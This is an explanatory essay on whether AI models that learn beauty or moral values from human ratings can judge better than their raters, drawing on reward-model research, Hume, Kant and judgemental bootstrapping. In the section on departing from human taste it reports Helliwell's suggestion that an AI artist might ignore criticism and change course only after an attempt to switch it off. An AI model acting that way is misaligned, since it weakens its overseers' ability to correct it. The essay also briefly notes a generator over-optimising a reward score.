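# Can an AI That Learns Beauty or Other Values From Human Judgements Outperform Those Judgements?

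## What would it mean for an AI to outdo the judgements it learned from?

Many AI systems learn to tell good from bad by reproducing human judgements of pictures, texts or courses of action, and are then used on cases that nobody has judged. The people who gave those judgements make mistakes and disagree with one another, which raises the question of whether a model that learned from them can judge better than they do. A good part of the difficulty is saying what "better" means for beauty or moral rightness, where people can't simply check who was right as they can in arithmetic.

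Beauty is a convenient example because developers have already trained AI on human judgements of it on a large scale. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a model from LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets. The model learned from people's ratings of images, from 1 to 10, in answer to the question "How much do you like this image". Another network summarises each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the model predicts the image's rating as a weighted sum of those numbers. LAION ran the model on 2.37 billion captioned images, of which about 600 million scored 5 or higher. Another team then used the higher-scoring images to train the first version of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions.

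### From verdicts to scores

Here, a judge is any person, panel or model whose ratings or choices train an AI. The simplest way to learn from judges is to fit a model to their ratings. The model starts with arbitrary internal settings and outputs a score for each image. Training squares the difference between each score and the human rating, then adjusts the settings to reduce the total of these squares over all images. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way on ratings from 1 to 5. It assigns a probability to each rating and outputs the weighted average, so an image with a 50% chance of a 4 and a 50% chance of a 5 scores 4.5.

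Ratings have a weakness: one person's 7 may be another's 5. Many developers therefore show people two images and ask which they prefer. This is also quicker. In a small trial with five people, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, measured 10.7 seconds per item for comparisons against 27.3 for ratings. But a choice between two images is not a score, and something has to link the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) writes out for images. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of images A and B, the chance that a person prefers A is

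$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same chance. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent.

Training starts with the recorded choices and uses the formula to look for the scores that would have made those choices most probable. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the score gap that fits best is very close to 1. Because the model computes scores from features of the image, it can also score an image that nobody has compared with another. Researchers call the result a reward model, meaning a model that learns from human comparisons or ratings to score new outputs as people would. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban,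 Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one that learned from about five million votes on the output of more than a hundred image generators.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula makes a preference depend on the separate quality of each image and leaves out any interaction between the two. The formula also does not distinguish noise from settled taste, which matters a good deal for this subject. A gap of 1 between the scores fits a hundred people who all waver and each pick A about 73 per cent of the time, in which case the votes for B are noise. The reward model ends up with the same two scores if 73 people always prefer A and 27 always prefer B, although the votes for B then reflect settled taste.

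The ratings or comparisons from which an AI learns are its *training signal*. What they are meant to convey, here beauty, is the *target concept*. LAION's question asks about liking rather than beauty, so its signal already differs from the target. Bethi and colleagues keep separate scores for the two in their set of 477 paintings, because people may like works they do not find beautiful. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where LAION's ratings came from and found the signal even more mixed. The largest batch came from a photography contest site, where voters marked each picture against the theme of a contest, and pictures on themes such as fear drew lower marks. In another batch, the fifty busiest volunteers supplied 87.4 per cent of the ratings. A model that reproduced all these ratings exactly might still judge beauty poorly.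 Its score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, say the same of learned scores for writing and other open-ended tasks.

### Three meanings of "better"

The easiest sense to test is predicting a panel's verdict more accurately than a single person does. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), whose employer sells beauty advice, compared commercial AI models with 2,513 people who had rated 102 photographs of faces. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT correlated at .74 to .76 with the panel's average ordering, while a typical person correlated at .59 with the average of everyone else. A fourth model, Grok, did no better than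 a typical person.

How much this shows depends on which people the model is compared with. The photograph-rating model in *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation* (Kong, Shen and colleagues, 2016) agreed with the panel average more closely than the average rater did, but less closely than the raters who had scored the most images. The test is also odd because it treats the panel's average as correct by definition, so no argument or later experience can overturn it. *Human centered AI art* (2026) argues that the usual procedure is backwards because human preferences are less stable than the programs that model them, and suggests that people could judge the programs directly instead.

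In a more ambitious sense, an AI does better if it agrees with what the same people would say after more thought, information or practice, or without some bias. A person improved in such a way is an *idealised judge*. This sense seems closer to what people have in mind when they hope that an AI could understand their values and not just their habits. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds it plausible that an AI might carry out her values better than she does. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, note that predicting what people would prefer with fewer cognitive limits requires a model of human thinking, and that data cannot identify the right model because nobody ever observes those preferences. This objection is weaker for modest improvements, because a researcher can give people another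 hour, or a course in art history, and ask again. It is stronger for improvements that no actual person could undergo. Grace adds that one person's reflection might end in different places depending on accidents of how it went, so there may be a range of idealised verdicts rather than a single one for the model to match.

In the most demanding sense, outdoing human judgements means being right by a *criterion*, an independent measure of the right answer that can be used to score both judge and model. Mathematics and programming have such measures. Yang and colleagues describe how a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Scoring by a criterion can show that a model was right where all the judges it learned from were wrong. Whether beauty has a criterion depends on what a judgement of beauty is, which philosophers dispute.

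A model can outdo human judgements in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a hundred people rate a cubist portrait from 1 to 10. Many find it baffling, and the average is 4.8, with a typical rating two points away from that. A model that learned from the same people's ratings of other pictures predicts 4.9, which is closer to the average than almost anyone's own rating. The hundred people then spend some months looking at cubist paintings and learning what the painters were trying to do. They rate the portrait again, and the average is 7.5. The model's prediction is now 2.6 points off, while someone who gave the portrait a 7 at first, and looked like a poor judge then, is only half a point off. More ratings from the first sitting would not have helped the model, because they would only have kept its prediction near 4.8.

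The second average might not have risen. People can study cubism and still dislike it, in which case the model succeeds both times. Or the panel might split, with half giving a 9 and half a 4, and then its average of 6.5 would match nobody's considered view. And if beauty does have a criterion, neither average determines what score the portrait deserves.

These numbers are imaginary, but averaging does hide real disputes of this kind. Taylor and colleagues recount that the compilers of the photography-contest data found that pictures that divided voters tended to be unconventional, and that LAION's model lost this information because it learned from average scores. When Taylor and colleagues ran the model on paintings, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of city scenes, scored 6.5 or more, as did one of 762 by Picasso. Most of the images the raters had scored were photographs, and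 most of the rest came from an early image generator. The model was extending their ratings to a kind of picture they had rarely if ever scored, so its scores shouldn't be read as the raters' opinion of Picasso.

### Judging better and creating better

So far the model has only scored existing pictures. Making pictures is a different ability, and many people who can pick out the best portrait in a gallery couldn't paint any of them. A generator can therefore make better images than its judges could without improving on their judgement. During training, it produces many candidates, a reward model scores them, and the generator becomes more likely to produce images like the ones that scored highly.

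Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev in this way, using a reward model and checklists of what each image should contain. Its rating rose by 69 points in blind comparisons by users of Arena, a public site for ranking AI models. These ratings are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores, and on the usual conversion a 69-point gain means that users would prefer the new version to the old about 60 per cent of the time. The model became better at creating images, but the improvement was measured by the users' own preferences, so it gives no reason to think the model has better taste than they do.

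A model that judges images well may also be a poor guide for generating them. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator on a reward model's score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Even without such a failure, a generator that aims at average appeal may serve a particular request badly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* that this aim works against users who deliberately ask for something abstract, rough or uncomfortable.

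### Random and systematic error

Whether a model can improve on its judges, in any of these senses, depends heavily on the kind of mistakes they make. *Random error* varies from one judgement or judge to the next: a slip of attention, a bad mood, a strict or generous use of the scale. *Systematic error* is error that judges share or repeat. For judge *j* one can write

$$\text{rating}_j = t + b + e_j$$

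where *t* is the right answer, *b* is the lean that all the judges share, and *e*<sub>*j*</sub> is the part peculiar to this judgement. If the individual parts are independent, average to zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, then the average of *n* judges has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Take a shared lean of one point and individual errors of about two. One judge is typically off by 2.2 points and the average of 25 judges by about 1.1. Ten thousand judges are still off by 1.

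Averaging can help a great deal when individual ratings are noisy. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) studies people's ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph, on which two raters differed by 1.17 points on average. It estimates that the highest correlation any model could show with such ratings is .366 with one rating per photograph, .780 with ten and .870 with twenty. A low score against a single rater may therefore reflect noise in that person's ratings more than any fault in the model.

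What counts as error, though, depends on which sense of "better" is meant. If the right answer is the panel's average, then everything peculiar to one person is error, including a considered taste that differs from the majority's. Grandas and colleagues cite two studies that attribute roughly 60 per cent of the variation in ratings of facial attractiveness to shared taste and 40 per cent to individual taste. Averaging removes individual taste along with lapses of attention. In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) report that their model of the average rater ranked photographs in a way that correlated at .640 with a typical individual's judgements, but at only .457 for the fifty people who agreed least with the crowd.

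By contrast, systematic error (*b*) is zero by definition when measured against the panel's own average. It appears when the right answer is an idealised judge's verdict or a criterion, and is 2.7 points in the cubist example. Comparison with a second group of judges can also reveal it. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), three AI models rated 347 photographs for beauty on a nine-point scale. The models' average was closer to the human average than a single person's rating typically was, but it was 1.3 to 1.4 points too high almost everywhere. Pooling the three models did not remove this error.

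Subtracting a constant corrects an even bias like this one, which never changes the order of the pictures, but a bias against only some kinds of picture does change it. Taylor and colleagues suspect a bias of this second kind in LAION's model, whose raters were mostly English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, the model scored 177 at 6.5 or higher, none of them from the African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Western taste is one explanation, but the Greek and Roman collection had none either, which suggests that part of the bias is against photographs of objects and in favour of flat pictures of scenes and people. We can't tell from the original ratings which explanation is right, because judges who share a bias also agree with one another.

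## Can a judgement of beauty be mistaken?

Perhaps a judgement of beauty only reports how a person feels. If so, the hundred people who disliked the cubist portrait made no mistake, and their feelings just changed when they came to like it. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) sets out this view, now known as subjectivism, before arguing against it. On this view, a thousand different feelings about the same object can all be right, because a feeling does not refer to anything beyond itself, whereas only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true.

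If subjectivism is true, an AI could correct very little in human judgements of beauty. A tired rater may press the wrong button, or politely give a 6 to a picture that bored them, and a model that has learned the rater's habits might estimate their feeling more accurately than the recorded score does. It might even predict that the rater will love the picture in ten years, but it could not discover that the picture was beautiful all along. A cruder version of the view equates beauty with whatever most people call beautiful, so a model could correct individuals who disagree with the majority, but never the majority itself.

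Hume replies that nobody really believes all tastes are equal. Ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would seem as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. We treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit. Hume thought it equally obvious that the essayist Joseph Addison was a far better writer than John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, but few critics today would agree. A model that learned from educated opinion in 1757 would have copied that ranking. If the ranking was a mistake, subjectivism is false, but a whole class of good readers can also be confidently wrong.

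### Hume's true judges

Hume agrees with the subjectivist that beauty depends on feeling. He adds that certain qualities in objects naturally produce the feeling, and that some people detect them better than others. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both find it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume calls this sensitivity delicacy. A true judge also needs practice, wide comparison with other works, freedom from prejudice, and enough good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Hume thinks such people are rare, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

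The people who rate images for AI training often fall well short of Hume's standard. Hume wants a critic to study a work more than once, because hurried thought on a first look confuses the feeling of beauty. The volunteers in Bethi and colleagues' trial took under eleven seconds per comparison. A model could improve on such raters by giving due weight to a feature most of them overlooked, or by discounting a fashion that misled them.

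The key in the wine story proves that there was iron in the barrel, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. An AI might likewise detect details in a painting that no rater can see, and other instruments could confirm them, but that would not show how much those details matter to the painting's beauty.

Hume's answer is to appeal to what the bad critic already likes. Show him a principle of art, illustrate it with works in which he feels its effect himself, then show that it applies to the work he misjudged. He has to conclude that the fault is his own. A model can do something similar with one person's ratings. Suppose a woman consistently prefers photographs in which the light picks out a single subject, but marks one of them down because it reminds her of a miserable holiday. A model of her ratings gives that photograph a high score, and by her own standard the model may well be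 right. (It may also have missed some other fault that she noticed.)

### Who counts as a suitable observer?

Hume compares beauty to colour. An object's true colour is the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye, so a person with jaundice can be wrong about it even if colour exists only in perception. Philosophers call this kind of account response-dependent. Applied to beauty, it is roughly that something is beautiful if and only if suitable observers would take the right kind of pleasure in it under suitable conditions.

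Suppose a picture's beauty depends on how suitable observers would respond to it. Perhaps no suitable observer has ever seen the picture, in which case everyone who has rated it may be wrong. An AI that predicted how suitable observers would respond would be right where those raters were wrong. This gives a clear meaning to the claim that an AI can outperform the people it learned from, provided that someone can say who the suitable observers are.

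Good judges of colour are fairly easy to find, since most people have healthy eyes. Hume's true judges of beauty are rare, so we won't find them by looking for the middle of a panel. If we define them as the people who admire beautiful works, the account is circular, because it also defines beautiful works as the ones good judges admire. Hume insists that whether someone is sensible and unprejudiced is a question of fact, which would avoid the circle. But he also writes that the best test of delicacy is an appeal to models that nations and ages have agreed on, which makes the account circular again.

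One solution is to identify good judges by tests that don't depend on what they like, such as whether they can tell a painting from a slightly altered copy, how many paintings they have studied, and whether they stand to profit from this one. But we would still need a reason to give people who pass these tests authority over beauty. A wine taster could detect a trace of iron in wine every time and still prefer dull wine. Hume's evidence for the connection is that people of ordinary taste come to enjoy the finer points once someone shows them, and that Homer still has admirers after two thousand years of changing fashions. This gives the connection some support, although Homer would have much the same record of admiration if schools had kept teaching him.

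Developers already make choices of this kind. Guo and colleagues report that the makers of HPSv3, a reward model for images, required raters to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time. This is a rough version of Hume's search for true judges. The makers then kept only pairs of images for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent, which removed most of the cases where good judges might differ.

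Hume thinks two groups can pass every reasonable test and still disagree. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and where neither side is at fault, no standard can decide between them. Hume's account can still be right, but it settles fewer disputes. Suppose the first group gives painting A an 8, B a 6 and C a 3, while the second gives A a 6, B an 8 and C a 3. A model that puts C first is mistaken by both groups' standards. There is no right answer about whether A or B is better, but a reward model ranks them anyway because it gives every picture a single score. If 60 per cent of its ratings come from the first group, A averages 7.2 and B 6.8, so A ranks higher only because whoever recruited the raters drew more of them from that group.

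One could avoid the gap by calling something "beautiful for the first group", but this gets closer to subjectivism as the groups get smaller. One could also set stricter standards for the judges until they agreed, but nobody knows whether they would.

It is also hard to tell a blameless difference in taste from a defect. Hume assumed that a peasant who admired a crude painting lacked practice, and did not consider that the peasant might have a different and equally good eye. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) take up an objection from feminist philosophy that supposedly universal standards of taste tend to be the preferences of people who already had cultural authority. They asked 165 people to choose between pairs of photographs that earlier raters had scored. The old scores correlated at only .27 with scores derived from the new choices. Some of the disagreement must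 be noise, since each photograph appeared in only about three of the new comparisons. The two groups also answered different questions, the new group about which picture they enjoyed more and the earlier raters about aesthetic quality.

The old scores also predicted some people's choices much better than others', with accuracy ranging from 28.75 to 57.5 per cent. Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some tastes better than others. The range is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each figure rests on about 80 choices, and chance alone would produce roughly that range among 165 people even if the scores suited everyone equally. But the objection doesn't depend on the experiment, because a panel's agreement can't show whether people outside it have worse taste or just different taste.

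### Kant on demanding agreement

Kant (1790), in *The Critique of Judgement*, separates the beautiful from the merely agreeable. A person who enjoys Canary wine should say that it is agreeable to them, and need not dispute anyone else's dislike of it. But Kant thinks it ridiculous to call a building beautiful "for me". Someone who calls it beautiful demands that everyone take pleasure in it, whether or not everyone will. By this test, when LAION asked its raters about liking, it invited them to report only what was agreeable to them.

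Nobody can back the demand for agreement with proof. Kant writes that a reader who dislikes a poem will not give way to a hundred admirers or to the rules of famous critics, and would sooner suppose the rules are wrong. The method Hume recommends for bad critics therefore fails, because Kant's reader refuses to listen. Other people's disagreement may make him doubt his judgement and reread the poem, but only his own pleasure in it can change his verdict.

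A judgement of taste can still be mistaken, because it has to be free of personal interest, such as wanting to own the object, and people often think they have set their private pleasures aside when they haven't. Kant even allows that the whole public might have false taste. Goree and colleagues point out that researchers who average ratings treat the average as Kant's disinterested judgement and individual differences as noise. But averaging doesn't remove an interest that the raters share, such as a weakness for pictures of the life they would like to lead. Kant also denies that a count of votes could establish beauty.

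An AI could then rank pictures as disinterested people would, and so correctly disagree with raters whose pleasure came partly from envy or desire. But unless it took pleasure in the pictures itself, it would not be judging their beauty. For Kant, "this tulip is beautiful" is a judgement of taste, while "all tulips are beautiful" is an inference from many such judgements. A model's score is also an inference from other people's judgements. It can give a person reason to look at a picture again, but not to call it beautiful.

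### Realism and what AI models have in common

Realists hold that some things are beautiful regardless of how anyone feels about them. If they are right, everyone could be wrong about a painting, even the best critics in perfect conditions, and an AI might discover the mistake. But it is hard to say what would count as evidence of the mistake, because people have so far detected beauty only through their own responses.

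*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) offers evidence from how several AI models represent photographs. The photographs came from AVA, a collection rated on a photography contest site, and were sorted by rating into aesthetic, unaesthetic and ambiguous. Each model turned every photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers. DINOv2-Large had learned from images without captions, while models from two other families, similar to CLIP, had learned to match images with captions. Embeddings from different models are not directly comparable, so Rusnak checked which photographs each model placed close together. For example, if two models each list the ten nearest neighbours of a sunset, and four photographs appear on both lists, the models agree on 40 per cent of that sunset's neighbours. Agreement was distinctly higher for the aesthetic photographs than for the unaesthetic or ambiguous ones.

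Rusnak argues that a model trained only on images, without captions, has no access to the ways people use the word "beautiful". If beauty were just a matter of how people apply the word, such a model should not capture the structure of beauty. Rusnak concludes that beauty has an objective basis in the order of the physical world, which people and machines both pick up, although human culture helps to shape what they perceive.

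Shared culture in the training data explains the result at least as well. Human taste gets into a model through captions, but also through people's choices about what to photograph, keep and post, and Rusnak grants that people filter heavily for beauty. Models of both kinds will therefore have been trained on more well-composed sunsets than failed snapshots, and they are likely to agree more about the kinds of image that were more common in training. Goree and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that AVA's ratings capture a style common on photo-sharing sites, which makes the overlap with web images less surprising. Highly rated photographs also tend to be sharp, with one clear subject, which might make them easier for any competent model to sort than blurred or cluttered ones.

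Better experiments could separate these explanations by comparing equally sharp photographs of the same subject, some beautiful and some ugly, or by training the models on pictures that nobody selected, such as those taken by cameras on a timer. If the models still agreed more about the beautiful pictures, culture would explain the agreement less well. But the result would not favour realism over Hume, who also thought that some qualities in objects are naturally fitted to please. The experiment also could not reveal a case where the voters were wrong and the models right, because a photograph counted as aesthetic only if contest voters liked it.

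### Departing from human taste

Most writing on the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, is concerned with people's lives and welfare. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the usual solutions also apply to taste, and that people should not want AI to be fully aligned with their taste. An earlier version of the argument, in the doctoral thesis *Art-ificial* (Helliwell 2022), considers the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, which it learns from behaviour. An AI painter built this way might produce a picture ahead of its time, which critics mock and nobody buys. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* met hostility even from his friends, and Matisse seems to have taken it for a hoax. Van Gogh carried on despite rejection, but the AI would switch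 to painting something people liked more.

Helliwell therefore supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate position that AI should share some but not all of the values people now hold. She suggests that an AI artist might ignore frowns and bad reviews, and change course only after a stronger reaction, such as an attempt to switch it off. Reward models seem to discourage the kind of work she has in mind. Guo and colleagues report that the reward model HPSv3 scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while conventionally attractive AI images can reach 10 to 15.

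Departing from human taste can help create aesthetic value, but it doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Helliwell's main example of such value is weirdness. Image generators used to put facial features in the wrong places and add spare fingers, failing in ways that no human painter would, and people found the results fascinating. Vlaad (2026) similarly argues that artists can exploit the biases of AI systems to give their works an aesthetic feature of their own, which Vlaad calls misalignment. But random coloured dots are further from human taste than a portrait with three eyes, and they bore people. Departing from taste produces things that nobody would otherwise have made, and a few of them are worth looking at.

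In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#14 Alice Helliwell*, the hosts ask whether innovative art creates new values or broadens our understanding of old ones. Helliwell leaves this open because her argument works either way: an AI that learns from behaviour can't detect a value that people haven't yet shown. But the answer matters a good deal to whether a judgement of beauty can be mistaken. If *Les Demoiselles* created a new value, its first viewers may have been right by the standards they had. If the value already existed, they were wrong, and an AI that defended the picture in 1907 would have judged it better than they did.

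Van Gogh and Picasso are also the cases that turned out well. The public must have ignored a great many painters whom later generations ignored too, so rejection alone is not evidence of merit. Later human viewers vindicated Van Gogh, so his example supports an AI that departs from present taste in a direction people will eventually follow, which is much harder than merely departing from it.

Helliwell's evidence that AI taste is likely to differ from ours comes from older image-recognition programs, which relied on texture where people rely on shape. The newer models that Abe and colleagues tested came closer to the human average than a typical person did. With such models, overly conventional taste may be a bigger worry than alien taste.

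### The same choice in ethics

The same options exist for moral judgements. Someone who calls an act wrong might be expressing a feeling, claiming that informed and impartial people would disapprove, or stating a fact that holds whatever anyone feels. If the second view is right, an AI could improve on its raters' judgements by working out what they would say under better conditions, as some researchers have proposed.

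Moral judgements differ from judgements of beauty in ways that matter here. Kant held that judgements about the good rest on concepts, unlike judgements about beauty, so people can argue from those concepts. If so, a model might show a rater that a verdict conflicts with a principle the rater accepts. It is also harder to call a disagreement blameless when one side thinks the other is hurting somebody. Hume accepted that some readers would prefer Ovid to Tacitus, but he refused to make the same allowance for poets who admired cruelty.

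According to moral realists, everyone could agree on a moral judgement and still be wrong. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine what evolutionary debunking arguments imply for AI. These arguments hold that natural selection favoured moral intuitions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would have favoured them whether or not they were true. If so, all humans may share the resulting errors.

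## How can a model of one judge be more accurate than the judge?

One person's slips from case to case are much easier to remove than errors that everybody shares, which are hard to find. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists found that a simple formula could often remove these slips using only the person's own judgements.

Suppose an admissions tutor marks 200 applicants after seeing three numbers for each: an exam score, a school grade and a rating of their references. A researcher fits a regression to the marks, which means finding the weighted sum of the three numbers that comes closest to them, and then uses that sum in the tutor's place. The researcher never needs to know which applicants went on to do well. This method is called *judgemental bootstrapping*. Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) traces the name to the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the idea of lifting oneself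 by one's own bootstraps. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.)

A model of the tutor can be more accurate than the tutor because it is consistent. The tutor gets tired, or marks a decent applicant down after reading about three brilliant ones, so two applicants with identical numbers can get different marks. The weighted sum gives them the same mark. Tiredness has nothing to do with an applicant's ability, so removing its influence makes the marks more accurate. But the weighted sum can also lose some of the tutor's insight. For example, the tutor may rightly ignore a poor grade when the exam score is superb, which no weighted sum can express. The model is more accurate than the tutor if the errors it removes matter more than the insight it loses.

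### The lens model equation

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when this happens, using an equation from what psychologists call the lens model. In this model a judge has to infer an unknown fact from imperfect cues, such as the tutor's three numbers. The researcher fits one regression to the judgements and another, on the same cues, to the criterion. The judge's accuracy is the correlation between the judgements and the criterion, and it equals

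$$r_{\text{judge}} = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- *R*<sub>*e*</sub> is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the task is.
- *R*<sub>*s*</sub> is the correlation between the judge's judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is 1 if the judge behaves exactly like a formula.
- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
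- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the formula in the right direction.

The equation follows from rescaling the judgements and the criterion so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Each is then the sum of a part that its regression predicts, with a standard deviation of *R*, and a remainder, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *R*²). The correlation between judgements and criterion is now their covariance, which is the sum of the covariances between their parts. The covariance between the two predicted parts is the equation's first term, and the covariance between the two remainders is the second. Each predicted part has zero covariance with the other variable's remainder, because the remainder from a regression is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues.

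Now put the model in the judge's place. A weighted sum predicts itself perfectly, so *R*<sub>*s*</sub> becomes 1, the second term vanishes, and the model's accuracy is *G* × *R*<sub>*e*</sub>. The model therefore wins when

$$G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by not sticking to the formula, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains from insights the formula lacks. If *C* is zero, the model will be more accurate than any judge who has some skill at weighting the cues but is somewhat inconsistent.

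A low *R*<sub>*s*</sub> can mean that the judge is erratic, or that the judge perfectly follows a rule that no weighted sum can express. *C* shows whether the judge's departures from the formula are useful, but calculating *C* requires a criterion.

### Twenty-nine clinicians

Goldberg tested the method on judgements that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected. For each of 861 psychiatric patients, 29 clinical psychologists looked at 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The criterion was the patient's diagnosis as psychotic or neurotic, which doctors had based on fuller information. This diagnosis was also a human judgement, and closer to an idealised judge's verdict than to a physical measurement. Meehl had picked the task as a hard one for weighted sums, because clinicians believed that the pattern of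 the scores mattered more than the individual scores.

The typical clinician's ratings correlated at .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at .31. Goldberg's averages were *G* = .68, *R*<sub>*e*</sub> = .46, *R*<sub>*s*</sub> = .77 and *C* = .08, which give

$$r_{\text{judge}} = .68 \times .46 \times .77 + .08 \times .888 \times .638 = .241 + .045 = .286$$

$$r_{\text{model}} = .68 \times .46 = .313$$

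The judge's figure differs slightly from .28 because of rounding and averaging. Departing from the formula lowered the typical clinician's accuracy by .072, while insight raised it by .045. The clinician would have been more accurate than the formula if *C* had been above about .13 instead of .08.

The gain of .03 was small but fairly consistent. Of the 29 clinicians, 25 were less accurate than their own models. Goldberg also fitted the models to some of the patients and tested them on the rest. Models fitted to half the patients beat 86 per cent of the clinicians, and models fitted to a tenth, about 86 patients, beat 72 per cent. Results varied more between hospitals. In one sample of 42 patients the typical model gained .10, while in another of 181 it lost .07.

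Goldberg then averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians and fitted a model to the average. The panel scored .35 and its model .33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, which raised *R*<sub>*s*</sub> from .77 to .89 and left the model little to remove. It had also made the panel's remaining departures from a weighted sum more informative, with *C* at .13 instead of .08, because individual errors no longer hid what the clinicians had all noticed. The model left those departures out, and so lost that shared insight. Armstrong describes a similar result for 16 managers who predicted the success of life insurance agents, where modelling their combined forecasts did not improve accuracy.

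So modelling and averaging are partly substitutes, and averaging worked better here, since the panel's .35 also beat the typical individual model's .31. One reason is that a model of one judge keeps that judge's mistaken weights, while a panel can average them out. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses an experiment with 428 people to estimate how much of a person's error changes from one occasion to the next. Averaging two guesses that a person made three weeks apart was as good as averaging the guesses of 1.32 different people. This implies that at least 49 per cent of a person's own error had changed in the meantime. The rest is a personal bias, which a model of that person would keep and which only other people's guesses can average away.

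Averaging requires every clinician to rate every patient. A model of the panel takes less work, because it can rate new patients by itself, and its accuracy of .33 was still higher than the typical clinician's.

### Random weights

Dawes at first thought that bootstrapping worked because people follow sound principles but follow them badly, and a model distils the principles. He retracted this in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." A test with random weights had changed his mind. A research assistant generated 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction tasks. The weights were random except for their direction, so a higher exam score always counted in an applicant's favour, but by an arbitrary amount. Dawes also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and giving them equal weight.

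In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes later compared the results for five tasks. The figures are correlations with the criterion, and the last column shows the correlation that the best possible weights would have achieved.

| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's psychiatric diagnoses | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
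| Graduate students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Graduate students' grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Staff ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Made-up values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

The average random formula beat the judges on four tasks and tied on the fifth. It beat the models of the judges on three. Equal weights beat the models every time. (The admissions committee's .19 on the fourth task rests on only 23 students.)

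Dawes explains that weights can be some way from the best ones and still give nearly the same ranking, which he calls a flat maximum. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at .80, even though each gives double weight to a different cue. The correlation is even higher if *X* and *Y* tend to rise together, as exam scores and grades do. In Goldberg's data, dividing .30 by *R*<sub>*e*</sub> gives the average random formula a *G* of about .65, compared with .68 for the clinicians, so years of clinical experience had improved the weights very little.

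Consistency still matters on this account, since a random formula is as consistent as a model of an expert. But the account does not support the idea that the model captures the expert's skill at weighing the cues against each other. The expert's skill seems to lie in choosing the cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy, and then rated how severe each case was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

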